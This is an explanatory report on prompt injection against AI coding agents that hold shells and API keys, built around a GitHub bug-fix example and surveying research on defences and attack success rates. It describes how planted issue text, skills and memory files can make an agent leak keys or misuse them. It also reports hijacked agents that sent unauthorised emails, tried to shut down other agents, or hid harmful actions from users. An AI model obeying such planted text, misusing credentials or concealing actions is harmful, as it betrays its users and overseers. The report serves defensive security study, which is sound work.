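# Prompt injection in AI agents that have their own computer and API keys

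## The agent, its computer and its keys

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text the model will later process, such as a web page, an email or a bug report, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Against a plain chatbot, this mostly produces a wrong or misleading answer. An AI agent is more exposed because a program runs its language model in a loop, carrying out the actions the model requests and returning the results to it. Many agents now have a computer on which to run commands and a set of API keys, the secret strings that outside services accept as proof of who is calling. An attacker who redirects such an agent can use its computer and keys. No known defence reliably prevents this, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's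 National Cyber Security Centre, warns that developers may never be able to rule it out.

Suppose a small company maintains an open-source shopping-cart library on GitHub, the website where many software projects keep and publicly discuss their code. Somebody opens an issue, GitHub's name for a bug report, saying that refunds fail in certain currencies. A developer at the company tells a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent has a shell (a command line for running programs) and three keys.

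| Key | What it is for | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Model-provider key | Paying for each call to the language model | An environment variable |
| GitHub token | Reading the issue, uploading the fix, proposing it to the project | A file left behind by a command-line login |
| Payments key | Running the refund tests against the payment service | A configuration file in the project folder |

This arrangement is common. Some projects even start an agent automatically, without a developer, when an issue or a proposed change arrives. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 for automation files that refer to the AI companies' ready-made packages for this. They found roughly 30,300 files for Anthropic's package, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's.

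### The loop and the shell

The program around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the machine and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a short structured text naming a tool and its arguments. The model only proposes the call and cannot execute it (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026, *From model to agent*). The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can take hundreds of calls and ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

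In the shopping-cart case, an early tool call fetches the issue. Later calls search the code, edit a file, run the refund tests and open a pull request, which proposes the change on GitHub. The text of the issue reaches the model as tool output, in the same prompt as the developer's request, and the model has no reliable way to tell data from instructions. Codex resends the conversation at each step, and every new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one. A sentence that a stranger planted in the issue is therefore still in the prompt forty steps later, unless the harness has condensed the conversation.

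In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) divide an agent system into the model, the harness, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. They place the handling of credentials in the harness and point out that better reasoning does not determine what a tool has permission to do. For example, if the shell can read the payments key, changing the model does not remove that access.

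How much an attacker gains by steering the model depends on the model's tools. One tool in Bolin's sample list takes only a latitude and a longitude and returns a weather forecast, so an attacker who fully controlled the call could get only a forecast. Zhu and Cai point out that calls like this specify an operation and its arguments, so the service behind them can check both before acting. The shell tool's argument, however, is a command that can start any program on the machine. Xu and colleagues say the tool can search files, send requests to outside services, run Go or Java programs and start a web server, whereas OpenAI's older code tool ran only Python.

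Developers want agents to run code because it lets them do so many things. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026) observe that even agents with no connection to programming now do this, such as a customer-support agent that writes its own database queries. They also warn that anyone who can influence an agent that executes code can take arbitrary actions on the machine. A sandbox, the restricted computer in which the agent's commands run, limits what those commands can reach, but the agent can still run any code inside it.

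### Keys that work for whoever holds them

The three locations in the table are typical. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives to a program when it starts, and by default any program it launches receives a copy. Configuration files and saved logins are plain files in most set-ups, and a command running under the developer's account can usually open them. Ubl and Arora write that agents commonly run with no boundaries at all. On a laptop, they say, the agent can read project configuration files and the keys for logging in to other machines, and on a server it can read database passwords and access tokens. They add that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor come with sandboxes, but that these are often off by default. Their employer, Vercel, sells a sandbox, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger, but any developer can easily confirm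 the file locations.

Keys can also end up in places people don't expect. Isbarov and colleagues found that the standard GitHub step for copying a project onto a temporary machine wrote the job's access token, lightly encoded, into the project's own settings file, where an agent with a shell could read it. This affected whether real attacks succeeded, but simulated tests missed it. The team tried 69 ways of attacking agents on live GitHub automation, and 14 worked. AgentDojo, a benchmark that imitates an agent's tools without running the real infrastructure, rated 10 of those 14 as safe, and two other simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, rated all 14 as safe. The team acknowledges that the benchmarks' designers never meant them to model such machines, but the results are a reason not to judge an agent's exposure from the model's behaviour alone.

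A leaked key is so useful because most API keys are bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that everybody who possesses it can use in the same ways. The caller puts the token in a request header labelled "Authorization", and the service checks it without asking for proof that the caller also controls a cryptographic key that is never sent. The standard is written for access tokens, but the method works with bearer tokens from any source, and ordinary API keys behave in the same way.

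If a stranger gets the payments key, the payment service still receives a valid key and cannot detect from it alone that the caller has changed. The stranger can use the key only within its scope (the operations and resources it permits), and only until the company revokes it or it reaches its expiry date, if it has one. The sample token in the standard lasts an hour, but keys in configuration files often last until someone replaces them.

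### From a translation prank to planted text

The name "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which he asked the language model GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an order to disregard the task, and GPT-3 followed the order. The software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole because companies were already building products by pasting customers' text onto the end of their own instructions. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes part of that text. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that it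 looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

In Goodside's examples, the person typing was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, instead planted instructions in material that an application would retrieve on its own, and called this indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications that they built with GPT-4. Invisible text on a web page was enough to steer the chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. The team compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, which is nearly literal for an agent with a shell, because the text can lead it to run commands.

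Indirect prompt injection is the form that matters for agents, and security writers now commonly call it just "prompt injection." It differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. The developer in the shopping-cart case only asked for a bug fix, and she is the victim of the attack.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs very little access. Isbarov and colleagues assume a remote attacker who cannot change the project's main code, cannot read its secrets and has no administrator rights. He can only submit issues, comments and proposed changes through public forms. They also assume that GitHub, the machine running the agent and the model provider's service all work as designed. In the running example, the attacker has a free GitHub account and has written the bug report, but he has no access to the agent's machine or the company's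 accounts.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains why GitHub issues suit an attacker. Anyone can write an issue, and the maintainers' own agents read it, often with the power to change the project. Maintainers write the project's introductory page and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there would require maintainers willing to harm their own users. GitHub also leaves some of an issue's text off the page it displays but includes it when a program fetches the raw issue. In July 2026, somebody filed an issue with hidden text in Google's Gemini CLI project. Maintainers saw an ordinary complaint about a crash. The hidden text addressed the project's agent for spotting duplicate reports and was meant to make it copy a GitHub token to a place from which a later step might publish it.

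Attacks like this are rare. In 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, Nakibly and Babo found 43, or about one in 3.3 million. They searched only for hidden text, so their census doesn't cover instructions in plain view. More than half of the 43 targeted maintainers' own agents, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project first. When the researchers replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Only a year earlier, Brennan (2025) wrote in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* that his company, the agent developer OpenHands, had seen proofs of concept but no real attack. The census shows that real attacks occur, but it can't be used to calculate a particular company's risk, because attackers choose their targets and can try for free.

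A hijacked agent, one that is acting on injected instructions, can leak private data only if it has access to that data and can communicate with the outside. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists these two conditions and a third, that the agent reads untrusted content. Together, the three let an attacker steal data. Untrusted content is anything that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written.

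A shell with open network access meets at least the last two conditions. Brennan gives the example of curl, a standard command for fetching web addresses. The agent can use it both to download a page that an attacker wrote and to send data away. Willison observes that any tool that can make a web request can send stolen information in it, even if the request only loads an image. The keys on the machine are private data, so the shopping-cart agent meets all three conditions without anyone making a mistake. Blocking general network access alone would not change that, because the agent could still post a public comment on GitHub.

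Willison's three conditions concern the theft of data, so Isbarov and colleagues go too far when they call them the precondition for prompt injection attacks. An agent that approves a malicious change or deletes files does harm without sending out any private data, and Isbarov and colleagues themselves list approving malicious changes as a possible result of an attack.

### Theft and misuse

Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same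 directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No check had failed. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but it could not specify which authority it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would then write the debugging output with only the user's permission. The shopping-cart agent has a similar problem, since it holds the company's keys and takes direction from a prompt written by both the developer and a stranger. David C thinks that classical confused deputies can be fixed this way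 but language models cannot, because they are "inherently confusable".

An attacker can either steal the agent's key or misuse it through the agent, and the defences against the two differ. In a theft, the hijacked agent reads the configuration file and sends the payments key to the attacker, who can then issue refunds to himself from his own computer, even weeks after the agent has finished, until the key expires or the company revokes it. In misuse, the key stays where it is and the agent makes the harmful call itself. The attacker is then limited to what his planted text can get the agent to do while it is running, within the scope of the key.

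Ubl and Arora distinguish between stealing a key and misusing it when they discuss gateways, programs outside the sandbox that add the real key to outgoing requests. They write that code in the sandbox cannot copy a key it never receives, but can still make unexpected calls with that key for as long as it runs. A single fraudulent refund costs the company the same whether the key was stolen or misused from inside the sandbox. But someone who has stolen the key can issue more refunds whenever they like, and no restriction on the agent or its sandbox applies to them.

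An attacker can also misuse an agent's key to steal data without obtaining the key itself. Willison describes an exploit against GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which could read public issues, access private projects and create pull requests. By filing a public issue, an attacker could get the agent to copy private material into a pull request, where the attacker could read it.

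## How text the agent reads becomes a command it runs

Before the shopping-cart agent makes its first edit, its model has received text from at least three authors. The harness's maker wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that open every conversation. The developer wrote the request to fix the refund bug, and a stranger wrote the issue. The harness can store these texts separately, but a language model accepts only a single sequence, so the harness joins them end to end and splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

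Role markers are special tokens between the parts that label what follows as the system prompt, a user message, the output of a tool or the model's own reasoning. They began as a formatting trick, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). Early models might continue a question with another question, so people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" to get an answer. Developers later replaced the typed labels with reserved tokens that the software inserts, and also used them to rank authority. The system prompt now outranks the user, and the model should use tool output as information without taking commands from it. Companies train their models to respect this ranking, but the markers are just more tokens in the sequence, and nothing forces the model to obey them.

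The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In a standard model, the word "run" gets the same embedding whether the developer or the stranger typed it. A mechanism called attention then updates each position with a weighted sum over the positions before it. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) split this sum into two parts at the point where the model chooses its next action:

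*updated state = contribution from trusted text + contribution from untrusted text*

Both contributions pass through the same weights and end up in the same list of numbers. An engineer could force the second one to zero, but then the model couldn't use the issue and the agent couldn't fix the bug. The model predicts its next token from the combined list. If the predicted tokens spell out a shell command, the harness runs it. No component has malfunctioned, even if the command came from a sentence the stranger planted.

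### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name. The program sends the database a command with a gap where the name belongs, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database engine fixes the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so it can only compare the visitor's text with the names in its table. David C, in his analysis for the National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that this holds for any input. The programmer doesn't have to recognise an attack or predict its wording.

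The fix works because a database keeps commands separate from stored values. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares the separation that agents lack with a similar one in processors, a hardware feature that lets an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but never both. An attacker who writes data into a writable region cannot get the processor to run it.

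According to David C, a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. A harness may store the developer's request and the issue in separate fields, which looks like a parameterised query, but it joins the fields into one sequence before the model receives them. David C describes the usual countermeasures (training a model to prioritise its instructions, marking the data, detecting attacks) as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that doesn't have it.

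These countermeasures can make an attack less likely to succeed, but the separation they provide doesn't always hold. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* warns that an attacker can run an optimiser, a program that tries variation after variation until it finds a text that gets through. Parameterised queries have no comparable weakness for an attacker to search for.

SQL injection took a long time to subside, even though a complete fix was available. David C recalls that attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and that better defaults made them rare only after a decade of break-ins. He fears that companies will repeat the pattern by building language models into most of their applications before designing for the risk.

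### The same sentence in two READMEs

If the model can't keep the two apart, a company might put a filter in front of it to remove malicious instructions. But a filter that inspects only the words must treat an instruction the same way wherever it appears, and an instruction is often malicious only because of where it appears. For example, many software projects have a README, an introductory file that explains how to set them up, and many READMEs tell the reader to run an install script. That sentence in the shopping-cart project's own README tells the agent how to prepare the refund tests, but in the README of a package published by an attacker, it can start the attack.

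*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) explains this with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, which cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what conditions it may pass. Uploading a log file may be routine if the server belongs to the company and a leak if it belongs to a stranger. The agent can't tell from the request alone whose server it is or whether the developer would have agreed.

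A filter that also considered the author, and blocked every instruction from outside the company, would make the agent safer but prevent it from doing this job. The bug report comes from a stranger, and the agent has to follow its steps for reproducing the fault to do what the developer asked. A looser filter would have to decide which of the stranger's requests serve the developer's purpose, which is the same judgement the model was already getting wrong.

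Attackers can evade filters that look for suspicious phrases by rewording their instructions. David C advises caution about any product that blocks known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to say the same thing.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instructions. For example, the issue might falsely state that test refunds go to a certain account. The agent would then carry out the developer's request using an account the attacker chose.

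### More ways in, and ways to stay

The developer chose to show the agent an issue written by one stranger, but an agent with its own computer also collects text from many other people. To fix the refund bug, it opens files in the repository, some of them contributed by outsiders. It installs packages, reads their documentation, and may search the web for an error code. When a test fails, the shell returns error output, which can contain text from the package that failed or from the data it was processing. The harness puts all of this in the prompt as tool output, just as it does with the issue.

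A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that somebody installs to prepare an agent for a type of task. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, so an attacker who gets a malicious skill installed doesn't need the model to mistake data for instructions.

In other applications, attackers can deliver text without anybody asking the agent to read it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything.

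Most of these texts leave the prompt when the session ends, but many harnesses also give the agent a memory file for its own notes and load it at the start of each new session. An agent hijacked on Monday can therefore save an instruction that it reads on Thursday, during unrelated work. By then the stranger's issue is gone from the prompt, and the saved instruction appears among the agent's own notes with nothing to show where it came from. Deleting the issue would not remove the instruction from the memory file.

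*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case, documented by Shapira and colleagues, in which someone other than an agent's owner persuaded the agent to help write a set of rules in an online document and to link the document from its memory file. Outsiders could edit the document, and malicious instructions later appeared in it. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, removed or tried to remove people from a chat server, and sent unauthorised emails. Checking the memory file when the agent saved the link would have found nothing wrong, because the harmful text didn't exist yet. This is a single case, but it shows that an attacker may need to persuade the agent only once.

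### Can a model learn the difference?

Researchers have tried to measure and improve how well models keep instructions and data apart. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first formal benchmark. Each of its 9,160 items combines a task, its data and a harmless extra request called a probe. In one item, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains the word "murder", the model has carried out the probe.

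The team ran each item twice, once with the probe among the instructions, where the model should obey it, and once within the data, where it shouldn't. The separation score counts only the items on which the model obeyed the probe as an instruction:

*separation = items where it then ignored the probe in the data ÷ items where it obeyed the probe as an instruction*

The nine models scored between 13.3% (Microsoft's small Phi-3) and 73.2% (Google's Gemma-2B) out of a perfect 100%, and GPT-4 scored 20.8%. More capable models did no better, and within a family they often did worse, perhaps because they could manage both tasks at once.

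These scores are somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers put the data in the user message, which models are trained to obey. When they added a carefully chosen prompt that told the model which part to treat as data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the benchmark and still carried out hundreds of probes. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, raised the average score of the seven other models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But the share of probes they carried out when they were supposed to also fell, from 67.8% to 50.0%, so part of the improvement came from following instructions less well in general. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and the probes were not attacks, so the benchmark is better evidence of a trade-off between ignoring instructions in data and following instructions in general than of how today's models behave.

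The team suspected that a real solution would need a change in architecture, and *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) introduces one. It gives every token two possible embeddings. A token in an instruction keeps its usual embedding. For a token in the data, the software splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The software always applies this same rotation to data, so no wording in the data can undo it. The team then fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without showing them any attacks.

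Separation was between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than in the same models fine-tuned with markers and an explanatory prompt. The average attack success rate fell on four sets of indirect injection tests. This rate is the share of attacked prompts on which the output violated the original instruction.

| Test set | Markers and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
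| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks similar to the training format | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. On the third set, the rate for Qwen3 8B dropped from 47.0% to 8.1%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B barely changed. The tests also used standard benchmark attacks rather than adaptive ones, which an attacker would design specifically against ASIDE.

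The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a token belonged to the instructions or the data. With ASIDE, it was right every time from the first layer, so the model sometimes followed injected text even though the information about each token's role was present. ASIDE also assumes that the software knows in advance which text is data, and the researchers tested it only on single exchanges. In the shopping-cart case, the whole issue would count as data, including the steps the agent needs to follow.

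Ye and colleagues studied how ordinary models identify the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained classifiers to detect the marker from the model's internal state. Since the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The team then took user messages from 200 real conversations and labelled them as tool output. The style of the messages influenced the classifiers more than the label did. In four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifiers still gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

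This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. The team made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send away a private file when its task was to summarise a web page, keeping the harmful request the same and changing only the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the model's internal state least resembled its response to a user's message to 70% when it most resembled that response. The correlation could have another cause, but a separate experiment with harmful chat requests supports the team's explanation. In that experiment, rewriting the injected text to remove its characteristic style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

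An attacker therefore doesn't need to forge the markers. Even if software stops him from inserting a genuine user marker into an issue, he can still write like a user. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, and that they would need to identify roles correctly to resist new ones. The ASIDE results suggest that this would help but might not be enough, since the ASIDE models had reliable role information and still obeyed some of the injected text. The next section covers how far training has reduced success rates in the newest models.

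### What the impossibility proofs establish

Some researchers have tried to prove that prompt injection has no solution. Pant and colleagues make the broadest claim, that perfect prevention is impossible inside a model of the usual design. They assume that trusted and untrusted text pass through the same computation, that no unalterable mechanism keeps track of which is which, and that this computation also determines decisions such as whether to call a tool.

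First, they consider how often the best possible detector would misjudge whether an internal state came from trusted or untrusted text, if both were equally common:

*error = ½ × (1 − TV)*

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of states are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap means some errors, and at 0.9 the detector would be wrong 5% of the time. The untrusted text also contributes to the decision through attention. Finally, a request can be worded or encoded in infinitely many ways, and training covers only some of them, so good behaviour on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

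The third step shows that training alone can't certify a model as safe. It doesn't show that every model has a wording that defeats it, so "impossible" is too strong a word for the result. The overlap in the first step is also partly an assumption. Single words obviously overlap, because strangers and developers use the same vocabulary. But a model's later states also reflect the context, and the team assumes that those states overlap too, based on measurements from one small model.

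The property the paper proves unattainable is that a model makes the same decision however a request is encoded. This is not quite the same as safety from prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every planted command in every encoding would also have this property. The paper exempts designs that process trusted text separately, including ASIDE, and systems in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

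*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters that check prompts for any kind of harmful request. It proves that, if time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than the model can protect every conceivable model. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic device that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open. A harmful request hidden in one looks like an innocent prompt to the filter, but the model has time to open the puzzle and carry out the request. The proof relies on a model built for the purpose, which the authors admit is contrived, so it doesn't show that filters must fail for the models people use. It also applies only to detection.

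A third proof covers wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) show that no wrapper can treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every result safe all at once. They model prompts as points in a connected space, each with a danger score that varies smoothly. If a wrapper treats similar prompts similarly and leaves every prompt below the danger threshold unchanged, it must also leave some prompts exactly at the threshold unchanged. Those prompts are only borderline, and proving that clearly dangerous ones also get through requires assuming that danger rises steeply enough near the threshold. The theorem does not cover changes to the model, checks on its output, human review or filters that simply reject some prompts.

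The three proofs limit what training a model or screening its input can guarantee, but none of them shows that an agent system can't prevent the harm. A program outside the model can block an action without detecting the attack behind it. For example, if the sandbox has no route to the attacker's server, a command to send the payments key there fails even if nobody notices the injection.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that an agent meets the paper's definition of security, however the model behaves, if it permanently loses its injectable tools the moment it first reads untrusted text. The proof covers only injections that ask for a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance, and it excludes, among other cases, models that decide when to obey by looking at a secret. Under this rule, the shopping-cart agent could lose the shell as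 soon as it opened the issue. Designs that keep untrusted text away from the agent's plan try to reduce this loss of tools.

### How low a rate is low enough?

Perfect prevention may be the wrong standard. Clerks who pay invoices also read documents from strangers all day, and they occasionally pay a forged one. Companies still let them handle money, but set spending limits, require a second signature for large sums and accept some losses. David C similarly advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to reconsider using a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. The history of memory-corruption attacks is somewhat encouraging. Pant and colleagues describe how engineers spent about three decades adding partial defences against them. Attackers found ways around many of these defences, but together they made attacks much harder to carry out.

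The comparison with people is fair, but an agent is easier to attack repeatedly. The clerk may become suspicious after the third odd invoice, while an agent that starts each session fresh doesn't remember earlier attempts unless it saved a note. An attacker can also often rent the same model and test attacks in private until one works, and text that fools one copy may well fool thousands of others. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

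Whether a low success rate is acceptable therefore depends on how many attempts the agent will face and how much damage one success could do. Nakibly and Babo's census found few attempts on GitHub, which is a reason to tolerate a low rate for now. The damage depends on what the agent's keys allow. If the payments key works only in the payment service's test mode, a hijacked agent can issue only refunds that move no money, and the company can probably accept one success in a thousand. If the key moves real money, a single success could cost the company more than the agent has ever saved it.

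## What training and filtering achieve

Developers can train language models to ignore planted instructions. They can also add classifiers, programs that check what a model reads or tries to do for signs of an attack. Neither measure removes any of the agent's tools or keys, so the value of both depends on how rarely they fail against a determined attacker.

### How the defences work

The earliest defences changed only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart from the rest. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to direct the model back to that request.

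A developer can teach a model the order of priority among the system prompt, the user and tool output by training it on conversations in which these sources conflict. For example, the user asks for a bug fix, and a web page that the agent fetches contains instructions to do something else. The training rewards the model for finishing the fix and ignoring those instructions. The developer also has to include conversations in which the page contains useful, harmless directions, because otherwise the model could score well by ignoring every page it reads.

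StruQ, a research system from 2024, trained models on prompts with an injected instruction in the data, using the answer to the original request as the correct output. Its successor, SecAlign, paired each attacked prompt with two responses, one that serves the user and one that obeys the injection, and trained the model to make the first more likely relative to the second. Developers also use this method, called preference training, to make chatbots more helpful. Meta SecAlign, from 2025, is a large open model trained this way.

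These systems learned from attacks that their developers had prepared in advance. OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, a model that invents new attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play and rewarded it for the attacks it found. The model under attack has to resist them and still complete its legitimate task.

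Many of the classifiers that work alongside the model are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. If a classifier flags a text, the software withholds it or returns a refusal. A probe usually reads the main model's internal activations instead of the words. The ASIDE experiments suggest why this might help, since a simple classifier could tell data from instructions even when the model followed instructions in the data.

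A classifier can also check the agent's actions. A command that sends the payments key to an unknown server looks suspicious no matter how the issue was worded. A refund to the wrong account is harder to catch because refunds are part of the task.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers of defences often tested them on fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued that such tests reveal little, because a real attacker looks at the defence and then changes the attack. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences cover prompt injection, and two mainly target jailbreaks.

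In each automated attack, a program proposed candidate texts, scored how close each one came to working, and used the best to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model suggested changes to the most promising texts. In another, reinforcement learning also updated the attacking model. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated benchmark, but the adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, and the attack on StruQ worked in every case the team tried. The search keeps trying until it finds an attack that works, so these rates are not the chance that a single attempt will succeed.

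Classifiers did little better. The search got past three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71%. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office rules, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text.

A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. It raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call both times, since the call must then have come from the data. The search still succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full details of it, because the attacker could then write instructions that took effect only in the first run.

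Nasr and colleagues ran their tests under conditions that favoured the attacker. They set no tight limit on computing power, and in the classifier tests the attacker saw the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. An outsider attacking a company's private classifier would rarely see those scores, although anyone can download an open classifier and practise on it. The researchers also accept that classifiers are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

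Their results don't show how well newer training works. They point out that training on a fixed set of attacks also failed in image recognition, where the problem is older. Models there became meaningfully harder to fool only when developers generated new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red follows that approach, so Meta SecAlign's failure is weak evidence against it.

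### A public competition against thirteen models

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool in which people tested models by hand. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a normal task, and the participant could write one piece of the outside material it was about to read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide that action from the user in its final answer.

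Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the rate was 4.82% for agents with specialised tools, 3.13% for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% for coding agents. The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

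For an agent with keys, these figures are too low, because they leave out attacks that worked but were visible in the final answer. A thief who wants the payments key has little need for concealment, since he already has the key by the time the developer reads that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 24% of the cases where it took it, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the headline figure.

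In other ways the test was harsher than real life, because participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote the attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. But they had only one turn with the agent, so they couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. The rates also average over beginners and experts.

The team reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 of these that had beaten Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker who can beat Opus 4.5 has a good chance against the rest. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A single template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

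Those models are now old. Gray Swan repeated the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has since set up a bounty for attacks on commercial agents, including their harnesses.

### The newest models, by type of work

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, with each major release. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results for coding, computer use and browsing separately. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and the browser test used attacks by professional testers. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. All figures are for models that reason before acting.

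| Setting | Scenarios × attempts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser | 129 × 10 | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

In the card's coding and computer use tests, the safeguards were probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test used auto mode, which combines these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios on its own and in none with auto mode on.

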